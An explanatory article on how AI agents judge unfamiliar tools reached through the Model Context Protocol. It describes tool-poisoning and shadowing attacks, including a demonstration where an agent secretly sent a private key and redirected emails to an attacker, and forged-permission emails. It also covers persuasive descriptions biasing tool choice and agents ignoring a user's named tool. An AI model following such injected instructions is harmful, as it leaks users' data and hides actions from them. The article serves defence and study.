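# How cautiously AI agents treat tools they discover through the Model Context Protocol

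## How an agent meets a third-party tool while it is running

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside data and software. The AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. An application that supports MCP can connect to a program it has never used before, request a list of what that program offers, and pass the list to a language model, which may then use anything on it. Such an application is often an AI agent, a system in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so that it can choose the next one. The agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call by name to, for example, read a file, query a database or send an email.

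The protocol spread fast. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2026 and found 33,319 projects that involve MCP, after excluding toy projects and abandoned experiments. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

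People also increasingly install tools that act, meaning tools that change something outside the agent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act. Acting tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They make up only 36% of published tools, so the rise comes from a popular minority, mainly tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The figures are rough. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, and could not observe whether any agent then called the tools. These limits are unlikely to explain such a large shift, which makes mistakes more harmful. A malicious reading tool can mislead an agent or collect what the agent sends it, while an acting tool can also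 spend money or delete files.

### Host, client, server and model

An MCP host is the application the user interacts with. The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example. When the editor connects to the MCP server of Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, it creates a client, a small component that handles that one connection. It creates another client for each additional server. A server is any program that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts through the protocol, wherever it runs. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's machines, while a server that gives access to the user's files typically runs on the user's own computer.

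The language model is the fourth party and has no connection to any server. It reads text from the host and writes text back. When its output includes a request to use a tool, the host decides what to do with the request.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host keeps the conversation history to itself. This isolation limits the data a server receives, but it does much less to protect the model from the text a server sends, because the host combines the tool definitions from every connected server into one registry for the model. For example, a weather server never receives the user's email, but the model may read that email alongside the weather server's text.

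### A weather tool, step by step

The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification uses a harmless weather tool as an example. A user might connect a weather server and ask the agent whether New York is warm enough for lunch outdoors.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` message, which asks for the available tools and contains almost nothing else. The server replies with a list of tool definitions, which has only one entry in this example. The specification allows the fields below in each definition.

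| Field | Entry for the weather tool | Who normally reads it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | `get_weather` | The model, before choosing a tool and when writing the call; the host, to route the call |
| `title` (optional) | Weather Information Provider | The user, where the host displays its tools |
| `description` | Get current weather information for a location | The model, before choosing; the user, if the host shows it |
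| `inputSchema` | One required text parameter, `location`, with its own description: "City name or zip code" | The model, before choosing and while filling in the parameter; software that checks the input |
| `outputSchema` (optional) | None | The client, to check the result; the model, if the host passes it on |
| `annotations` (optional) | None | The host, as hints about, for example, whether a tool only reads |
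| `icons` (optional) | A small picture | The user |

Every entry in the middle column comes from the server's side. The exchange includes no check that these entries match the program they describe. Under the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Next the host places the definition in the model's context, the text the model works from at a given moment. The protocol does not specify how, but the name, description and input schema typically appear alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question, so the server's text reaches the model before it calls any tool. The model matches the question about lunch to the phrase "current weather information" and writes a request for `get_weather` with the location "New York".

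The host intercepts this request and finds the client for the weather server. That client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the argument. The server runs its code and returns the text "72°F and partly cloudy". The host adds that text to the context, and the model answers the user. The context now contains two pieces of text from the server, the tool's definition and its result.

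MCP never shows the model the code that produced the forecast. A remote server's code stays on the operator's machines. A local server's files are on the user's disk, and a coding agent could open them if asked, but the protocol does not send them. The model instead gets the server's account of the tool. The definition in the table could belong to a program that only fetches a forecast or to one that also records every place the user asks about.

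Developers had less of this problem with tools they built themselves. A developer who writes a weather function also writes its description, tests both with the model, and releases them together. Testing may reveal an error in the description, which the developer can then correct. With MCP, the maker of the host may never have heard of the tool. Microsoft's guidance on using the MCP server for its technical documentation tells developers not to hard-code tool names or parameter schemas, because the protocol allows the set of tools to change. The host's maker can therefore test how the model handles unfamiliar tools in general, but not how it handles each tool a user will later connect.

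An agent cannot reliably recognise a tool by its name. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The specification also warns hosts not to tell servers apart by their self-reported names.

### Loading definitions only when a task needs them

Putting every tool definition in the context at the start takes up a lot of space when there are many servers. *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, describes five common workplace servers whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before any work begins. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 available.

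Tool search is the usual way to avoid loading every tool definition at once. The developer still supplies all the definitions with the request, up to 10,000 of them, but marks most for later loading. At first the model sees only a search tool and a few tools that it needs constantly. When a task calls for something else, the model writes a query, and Anthropic's software searches the names and descriptions of the tools and their parameters. By default, it loads the full definitions of up to five matches, and the model chooses among them. Anthropic says this typically saves more than 85% of the tokens that the definitions would otherwise use. In an engineering post, the company also reported that tool search improved older models' accuracy with large tool collections, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

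Other developers have built similar systems. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model initially sees only the name and description of each MCP server, then sees individual functions after a search loads them. GitHub turns on tool search by default in its command-line Copilot assistant for models that support it.

With tool search, the model may first read a third-party definition halfway through a task, with the user's files or messages already in its context, rather than at the start, when nothing is at stake. The search also selects tools using descriptions that the server itself provides. Anthropic advises developers to include keywords that users are likely to use in these descriptions, which is sensible, but a dishonest developer can do the same. However, a definition that no search returns never reaches the model, so a hostile tool has fewer tasks in which to do harm.

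### Connecting, selecting and calling

Caution can enter at three points, and different parties usually hold the decision at each.

The user normally decides whether to connect a server, or a developer or company administrator decides for them. Connecting one often means adding an entry to a configuration file. The decision can be important because a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out. The paper cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and some of those servers were missing from the company's central inventory. It also notes that agents install packages and start MCP servers themselves, in which case the model makes a decision that most people would assume was theirs.

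The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. For example, it can call `get_weather` when a user asks about lunch and doesn't mention the tool. A host can hide some tools, but the model chooses among the rest, largely based on their descriptions.

The third decision is whether to make a particular call with particular data. The model writes the arguments, and the host can allow the call, block it or ask the user. This decision needs its own judgement even when the first two were sound. The weather tool's `location` parameter accepts any text. "New York" reveals almost nothing to the server, a home address reveals more, and a paragraph copied from a private document would also pass the schema. Calls to the same tool can differ even more in risk when the tool takes actions, because the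 same email tool can send a lunch invitation or a customer database.

How often a person checks such a call depends on the host. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the same document such words are formally binding only in capitals. The page on tools uses the capitalised "SHOULD", a recommendation, for having a human who can deny a call. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. In practice, developers decide when a call needs approval. An example in OpenAI's API documentation turns approval off for a search of public documents and advises keeping it on when sensitive data is involved. That seems reasonable, but it requires somebody to know beforehand which data a call will carry.

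### Bad servers and the two ways to be wrong about them

A server can deserve distrust because it is malicious, compromised or badly described. A malicious server's author meant harm from the start, and may write a description intended to steer the model, or an accurate-looking one for a program that secretly copies data elsewhere. A compromised server had an honest author, but an attacker has since taken over the author's account, the machine or the route by which updates arrive, so the server's good reputation is out of date. An honest author may also write a bad description, such as one that doesn't mention that "tidy up folder" permanently deletes files, or that the temperatures are in Celsius.

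Nobody knows how many tool descriptions mislead by accident, but there are reasons to expect many. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier study of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools only wrapped a company's existing API, and text that suited programmers with a manual may not suit a model. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so in some cases a model may be reading a description that no person checked closely.

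Malicious, compromised and carelessly written servers can provide identical tool definitions, but each requires a different response. An agent should avoid a malicious server entirely. If a server has been compromised, the user needs to withdraw an approval that was correct when given. A badly described tool may be exactly what the task requires, and asking the user about it or testing it on unimportant data would often be enough to make it usable.

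An agent can therefore err by trusting a tool too much or by refusing one it should use. Over-trust means believing a false description, following an instruction that the server had no business giving, or handing over data that the task did not require. Over-refusal means declining or avoiding a tool that is safe and useful. The damage from over-trust is easier to see, because a leaked password draws more attention than an unbooked train ticket, but the losses from refusals accumulate. Suppose that one tool in a thousand is malicious, and that an agent rejects every malicious tool along with 5% of the good ones. It will turn away about fifty useful tools for each malicious one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tools can do. It would be worth missing fifty weather forecasts to block a server that can empty a bank account, but not to block one that records city names.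 A test that counts only successful attacks would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses every tool, even though such an agent would be useless.

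## Telling directions for using a tool from orders the tool has no right to give

An agent cannot use an unfamiliar tool without following some of the text that comes with it. For example, the MCP project's own server for working with files has a tool called `read_text_file`. Its description, listed on the *Read Text File* page of Glama, a directory of MCP servers, includes a direction to use the `head` parameter when only the first lines of a file are needed. This direction is worded as an order, but it documents how to use the tool. A model that ignored it would load an entire log file to show the user the first ten lines.

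The protocol's designers count on descriptions having this influence. Some tools create something that lasts between calls, such as a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends putting the expiry rule in the descriptions of these tools, so that the model can see it when deciding whether to create a basket. An agent that didn't let descriptions influence its decisions would therefore be worse at its job.

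Attackers can also put instructions in a tool definition. This is called tool poisoning, and it is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from a third party as if the user or developer had written it. The poisoned text appears in the same fields as legitimate directions and is usually also phrased as commands. An agent can't tell the two apart by their form, so it has to consider what each instruction would make it do.

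### The demonstration of April 2025

The security company Invariant Labs made tool poisoning widely known on 1 April 2025 with its *MCP Security Notification*. The company had built a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Besides the two numbers, the tool had a third parameter for a free-text side note.

The description opened with an ordinary line about addition. The rest told the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into the side note. One was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains their credentials, and the other was a private key of the kind programmers use to log in to remote machines. The text falsely stated that the tool would fail otherwise, and it told the model to talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

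The user saw almost none of this, but the model read the whole description, opened both files and sent their contents to the server. The user had approved the call in a Cursor dialog that showed only the tool's name and a simplified view of the arguments. Even the expanded view left out the private key.

Invariant Labs reported a working attack on one product but did not say how often it succeeded. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured attack success rates from 0.4% to 49.7% across 18 models. They also inspected the code of eleven popular agent frameworks and found that all of them pass tool descriptions to the model without checking the content, so the route for the attack was still open.

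The false technical reason probably explains much of the attack's success. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 32 test cases that present a harmful step as an operating requirement, for example by claiming that a tool has to read a system file to configure itself. They argue that models that follow documentation faithfully are more vulnerable to this trick because they treat the harmful step as part of doing the job properly. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that more capable models were often more susceptible. Neither result is a general rule, since some of the newest and most capable models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests were also the most resistant.

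### Where the text can sit

An injected instruction can appear in a parameter's description as well as in the more obvious place, the tool's main description. Someone who reviews only the main description would miss one in a parameter's description, which the model uses when deciding what data to send.

Annotations offer less room for instructions because they consist of four yes-or-no hints and a free-text title. The title can hold an instruction, but it affects the model only if the host passes it on. When Shaikh and Montaruli tested injection through annotations, it succeeded in 24.3% of cases, close to the 27.2% for their main group of poisoned tools.

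A server can also publish general instructions about itself. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* page explains that clients place these ahead of the list of tools, so the model reads them before choosing a tool. For that reason, they may be the most natural place for honest advice on using several tools together, but they are also convenient for an attacker who wants to give orders about the whole session.

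Tool names are harder to abuse than descriptions. The specification recommends that names have at most 128 characters and use only letters, digits and three punctuation marks. One of Shaikh and Montaruli's test cases had a line break and a hidden comment in the tool's name, and in seven frameworks the service running the models rejected the name as invalid. A description can be any length and contain any text, because it is meant to explain the tool in ordinary language.

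### Misusing one tool and interfering with another

One of the two main effects of poisoned text is that the agent misuses the poisoned tool itself. In the addition example, the agent put the stolen data in one of the tool's parameters, and so sent it to the attacker's server as an ordinary argument. A user who could see the full call might have caught this, since a tool that adds numbers doesn't need a private key.

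A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses tools that belong to someone else. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trustworthy server that sent email and a malicious one that, again, offered to add numbers. This time the adding tool's description contained instructions to send every email to the attacker's address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem with delivery, and not to tell the user. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the agent used the legitimate email tool to send it to the attacker. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it means a poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it.

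Shadowing exploits the shared list of definitions that the host gives the model. The email server's author had done nothing wrong and could not have prevented the attack. The record of tool calls would not have looked suspicious at a glance, because it showed only a trusted tool being used for its intended purpose, with the wrong address in one argument.

A malicious server can also interfere by giving its tool the same name as a trusted one. Some software then keeps only one of the two definitions, which may be the malicious one. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to register tools with duplicate names. Its developers did not build this check to defend against poisoning, but it stopped the 14 test cases that reused a legitimate name, before the model had read anything.

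So nobody can judge a server's risk in isolation. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison warned that MCP makes it easy to combine private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. A blog post on annotations from the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), similarly attributes the risk to the session rather than to any single server. The same adding tool is much more dangerous when the agent can also use an email account than it is on its own.

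### Descriptions that compete for selection

Many tool descriptions are meant to influence the model but not to steal anything. If several tools can do a job, each developer would like the agent to pick theirs, and they can use the description to persuade it.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They took 258 requests from an existing benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool that differed only in its description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because models more often call whichever is listed first. With two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

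Adding one sentence to the description of a copied tool made models strongly favor the copy over the original. The sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A longer description, which also claimed that the tool was popular, actively maintained and trusted by OpenAI, raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. Some of these claims were effective by themselves. GPT-4.1 used a tool described as actively maintained more than four times as often as the same tool without that claim.

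Users lost little in this experiment because the two tools were identical. GPT-4.1 handled about 79% of requests correctly with the assertive sentence present, compared with 81% with both descriptions unchanged. The harm fell on the maker of the other tool, though it would fall on users if the heavily promoted tool were worse.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested that possibility with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and used a program to check that the praise contained no numbers or claims about capabilities. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as a weather forecast's resolution, helped about as much as one superlative.

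Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that was unfit for the task. When a tool's numerical limit was too small, such as 3 email recipients for a message to 120 people, praise raised nano's share of wrong picks from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. For tools that sought access to personal data the task didn't need, praise added at most three percentage points. That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the request in that test explicitly stated that no personal data was necessary.

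A tool's parameters, as well as the wording of its description, affect whether models choose it. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models released in 2026 on five tasks, changing one part of the tool definition at a time. Of the changes they tried, those to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the share of trials in which models chose it over an otherwise identical tool fell to between 1% and 10%. The models plausibly took the field to be for an account number rather than an email address, which is a sensible inference. An earlier study, *BiasBusters* (2025), found that the similarity between a request and a tool's description was the best predictor of selection. The two findings are compatible, since Li and colleagues compared tools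 whose descriptions suited the request equally well.

Li and colleagues also found that a clear requirement can override these preferences, including the preference for the first tool listed. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Promotional wording can influence the choice most when the request leaves several tools looking equally suitable, which is common with short requests.

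An agent should use the tool the user explicitly chooses, but it doesn't always. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two real MCP servers, Context7 and exa, that both retrieve documentation for programmers. The description of exa's tool strongly encouraged using it for any programming task and claimed the highest quality. Ye and colleagues report that a model could call exa's tool even after the user had asked for Context7 by name. They classify such descriptions as implicit tool poisoning, as opposed to the explicit kind, which contains a malicious order. The label seems harsh for ordinary marketing, but the description overreaches if it makes the agent disregard what the user said.

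They propose replacing the seller's description with one based on the tool's source code. TRUSTDESC uses a language model to write the new description, then runs the tool to check the claims. On 52 tools, agents completed a slightly higher share of tasks with the new descriptions, which cost about one cent each to produce. But the method needs the source code, which the user of a remote server usually doesn't have. An attacker can also adapt by giving misleading names to functions and variables in the code. When Ye and colleagues tried this, 45% to 67% of attempts succeeded.

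### Four questions about an instruction

Since honest and hostile descriptions both contain orders, a cautious agent needs some way to sort them. The questions below cover most cases:

- Does the instruction concern this tool's own inputs?
- Does the user's task need it?
- Would following it send data to a new recipient?
- Would following it hide something from the user?

The distinction between directions and orders applies to each instruction separately, not to the tool as a whole. The addition tool's description contained accurate directions for adding numbers, and following those was harmless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found that models have trouble separating instructions in this way. They gave agents emails that combined a request the user had authorised with one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request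 in 65% of cases, although other models did this much less often.

The table applies the questions to four descriptions. The first two paraphrase real descriptions, the third is invented, and the fourth summarises Invariant Labs' attack.

| Description | Own inputs? | Needed for the task? | New recipient? | Hides something? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the `head` parameter to read only the first lines | Yes | Yes, if the user wants only those lines | No | No | Follow it |
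| This tool is out of date; use the other read tool instead | No | Yes, as a better way to do the same thing | No, if both tools are on one server | No | Follow it |
| Log every request for compliance | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | No | Find out more, or do the task without it |
| An adding tool that requires a private key and silence about it | In form only | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse and tell the user |

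The first description comes from `read_text_file`. Following it changes only how the agent fills in one of the tool's own parameters, and the change serves the user's request.

The second redirects the agent to a different tool. Glama's *read_file* page shows such a notice on an older tool in the same official file server, and Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* has one for a tool that reads stored text. A rule that forbade descriptions from mentioning other tools would therefore flag ordinary maintenance. These notices are acceptable because the new tool belongs to the same server and does the same job, so the user's data goes to the same party as before. If a newly added server carried the same notice about another company's file tool and recommended its own, the user's files would go to somebody new. The agent can detect this only if the host identifies the server each definition came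 from.

The third description is harder to judge. Suppose it belongs to a tool that looks up customer records, on a server that also offers a tool for writing to an audit log. Many companies have to record who looked at what, so the instruction could be genuine. But the server already receives every call to its own lookup tool and could log those calls without the model's help. An extra call adds something only if it carries information the server doesn't have, such as the user's reason for the search or what the user asked other tools to do. An auditor may want the reason for a search, but asking for it could also be an excuse to collect conversations. One of the most successful attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests presented the theft of a file as compliance logging.

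The agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether this is a real rule. It could look up the customer, write nothing to the log and tell the user that the tool's description mentions one. If the developer's own instructions already require an audit log, the agent can log the lookup on the developer's authority. If nobody is available to ask, the agent might record only that a lookup took place, which would reveal little if the log turned out not to be a genuine audit log.

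The fourth description shows why the first question isn't enough. The side note was formally one of the tool's own inputs, so an agent that checked only for that would have handed over the key. Checking the request against the user's task reveals the problem, because adding two numbers doesn't require a key. Liu and colleagues saw Claude models occasionally refuse a poisoned tool because its demand for a private key had nothing to do with what the user wanted.

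Some answers also matter more than others. An instruction to hide an action from the user is close to decisive, since legitimate tools rarely need one. However, a description might reasonably include advice against showing internal record numbers, which hides clutter rather than an action. A new recipient is only a reason to pause and check, because every email needs a recipient and users often want a new one. Failing the first question is the weakest of the four signs, as the out-of-date file tool shows.

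### Why no such test can be complete

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any test of this kind will sometimes fail. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

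They apply the theory to an agent's actions and point out that an attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by lying about any of these facts. An agent that can't check such claims will sometimes obey an attacker if it believes them, and will sometimes refuse a legitimate request if it rejects them.

The paper includes a short proof. Suppose an agent has exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it has made, in two situations. In one, the compliance log is genuine and writing to it is right. In the other, an attacker has written the same description and writing to the log is wrong. Because the agent cannot tell the situations apart, the probability *p* that it writes to the log must be the same in both. Its chance of error is *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the honest case. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. For example, an agent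 that writes to the log 30% of the time will fall for 30% of these attacks and neglect 70% of the genuine logs.

Despite this result, one error may matter more than the other. Suppose a fraction *q* of such descriptions are attacks, each successful attack does damage *H*, and each neglected genuine instruction does damage *C*. The average damage is then *qpH* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*C*. This is linear in *p*, so always obeying or always refusing minimizes it, and refusing is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. If one such description in a thousand is an attack, refusing is better when a successful attack does more than 999 times as much damage as a neglected instruction.

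The proof takes as given which action is appropriate, though people may disagree about that. It also requires the two situations to look identical to the agent after every available check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment. If a trusted source can tell the agent which situation it is in, the proof no longer applies to that pair.

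The best reply to the argument is that the agent can often get more information. The host can identify which server sent a definition and where a call would go, whatever the description contains. Users know whether they meant to send a file to a new address. A company administrator knows whether the audit log exists. An agent that can consult any of them has an alternative to obeying or refusing, and it can often finish the rest of the task while it waits for an answer.

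Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can resolve individual cases, but they expect it to fall behind because attackers can invent unlimited stories and each check covers only some of them. They tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second copy of the model played the attacker, writing deceptive emails and learning from each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 tries each. The assistant eventually sent an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original deceptive emails. The most common trick was a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission.

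That is strong evidence that a model cannot reliably judge permission from text alone. It is weaker evidence about agents that can check, because the assistant was told to act directly, without asking the user whether to send. Asking would have exposed the forged permission immediately. The experiment also used emails, not tool definitions. An attacker who writes a tool definition usually has to do so before knowing who will read it, and gets less feedback when an attack fails.

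In their experiment with mixed requests, the rate of unauthorised emails fell from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2 once the user had stated that outside communication needed approval. Having seen earlier legitimate exchanges also helped. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated when it had no such history, and 7.0% when it did. An agent that has just discovered a tool is in the weaker position because it has no record of normal use to compare the tool's instructions against.

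## Deciding how far to trust an unfamiliar tool

An agent that has just found a tool has no record of how the tool behaves, but it usually has some evidence about whether to trust it. The tool's author may have labelled it as harmless, other people may have recommended it, and a scanner may have found no problems in its description. This evidence is easy to get but weaker than it looks. Reading the tool's code or testing the server gives better evidence but takes more work, and how much of it the agent needs depends on what it plans to do with the tool.

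### Labels chosen by the tool's author

The four behavioural hints among a tool's annotations joined the specification in March 2025.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | What a host might do if it believes a "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning first |
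| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

The defaults are pessimistic, so a host that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly and interacts with the outside world.

The Model Context Protocol blog post on annotations recounts a dispute over whether they are worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, and asked what a client could do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, untrusted unless the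 client trusts the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

Hosmer's position is strongest for hints that mark a tool as safe. A host that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so labelling it destructive changes nothing. Only a label that marks the tool as safe can change what the host does, and a malicious author would write that label. The hints are more useful when their author can be identified. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably let its agents skip confirmation for tools its own staff marked as read-only. According to the blog post, though, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions.

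Honest developers also leave labels out. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. They looked for destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 43% to 88%.

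Missing labels would do little harm if hosts applied the pessimistic defaults, but few do. Yao and colleagues also traced the code of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent development kits. In 39 of them, a destructive label made no difference, because they either asked the user regardless of the label or never asked.

To see what the defaults could achieve, the study paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 finished applications among those hosts. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool would run without any enforced human approval. If every application asked about each tool that lacked a read-only or non-destructive label, that share would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools labeled as safe. The 5.4% estimate rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when it includes destructive tools that the study's detection software missed. Users would also face many more questions. Among tools that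 looked destructive but were not, the share that triggers a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many dialogs may stop reading them.

A tool's hints can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov recorded the hints on 98,291 tools offered by remote servers in the registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). Of these tools, 26.0% had no hints, and another 39.9% had the same set of values: read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. This uniformity suggests that many tool authors copy a template or let software fill in the values, although one very large publisher also skews the totals. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so they could not tell how often the hints were accurate.

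### What popularity predicts

Many users judge a server by its GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks. In *Same Name, Different Server* (September 2026), Kraishan tested that habit with a census of the official registry, which then listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it automatically for 31 text patterns that correspond to eight kinds of weakness, such as accepting connections from anyone without a login.

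A text pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. This share, the scanner's precision, reached 93% for software components without a fixed version, which a single line of a file reveals. It was only 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands, because that risk depends on what the code later does with a value.

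Kraishan then multiplied each weakness's raw frequency by its precision. This lowered the estimated share of servers exposed without a login from 9.57% to 6.83%, the share with possible command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the share with any serious weakness from 11.14% to about 7.6%. The corrected figures depend on the judgement of the one person who did all the hand-checking, but they are more informative than the raw counts that many scanners report.

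The number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. After accounting for code size, age and a few other features, Kraishan estimated that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the star count multiplied the odds of a serious finding by 0.78. At that rate, a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. The star count alone is a weaker guide for users than this suggests, because popular servers also tend to contain more code, and servers with more code have more findings. In the raw data, the most popular tenth of servers had 0.68 times the odds of the least popular tenth, with no steady trend in between.

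About half of the scanned servers also had no stars. The weaknesses found in the census are mostly signs of carelessness. They make it easier for an attacker to take over a server, but they don't show whether its author was honest. About half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised between versions, so users may have starred something rather different from the current version. An agent should count popularity as only a small point in a server's favour.

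### How often a description fails to match the code

A label or a star is at best indirect evidence of how a tool behaves. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with behaviour directly, using 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

The program DCIChecker collects a tool's description, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and any helper functions that this function uses. It then prompts a language model twice, once to judge whether the description and the code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two verdicts differ, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons given for each.

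Asking both questions matters because each is unreliable alone. On 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, the question about consistency found only 47% of the real mismatches, because the model tended to accept whatever it was asked to confirm. The question about inconsistency found all of them, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false. Together with the third prompt, the two questions found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the alarms were correct.

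DCIChecker flagged a mismatch in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the whole collection and 11.20% of the 17,030 tools with a usable description. It flagged at least one mismatch on 35% of servers. The true share of mismatched tools is probably somewhat higher. In the hand-checked sample, 2.5% of the tools that DCIChecker had cleared were mismatched, and applying the sample's error rates to all the tools with usable descriptions gives about 13%.

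Most of these mismatches would waste an agent's time without endangering anyone. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description overstated what the code could do. In another 24.8% of mismatches, or roughly one in forty of all tools, the description left out side effects such as changing stored data, using a lot of computing power or sending information elsewhere. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also stores each city a user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service, possibly with no harmful intent.

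Ordinary security scanners usually miss such problems. Agent Scan, a scanner made for agent tools, raised an alert of at least medium severity on only 50 of the 197 mismatched tools that the researchers had confirmed by hand. An agent that relies on these scans will often accept a tool whose description is wrong.

### What a scanner's verdict is worth

A simpler scanner searches only the tool's description, not its code, for signs of tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli built one alongside their study of attacks on agent frameworks, published in November 2026. It flags descriptions that contain encoded text or wording typical of injected instructions, or that exceed 500 characters.

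They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions. Every detection came from the search for instructions. The check for encoded text looked for two common encodings, and the attacks used a different one. Other attacks got through because they put the harmful text outside the description, wrote it in another language, or phrased it as company policy.

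Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server, as the official file server's replacement notice does.

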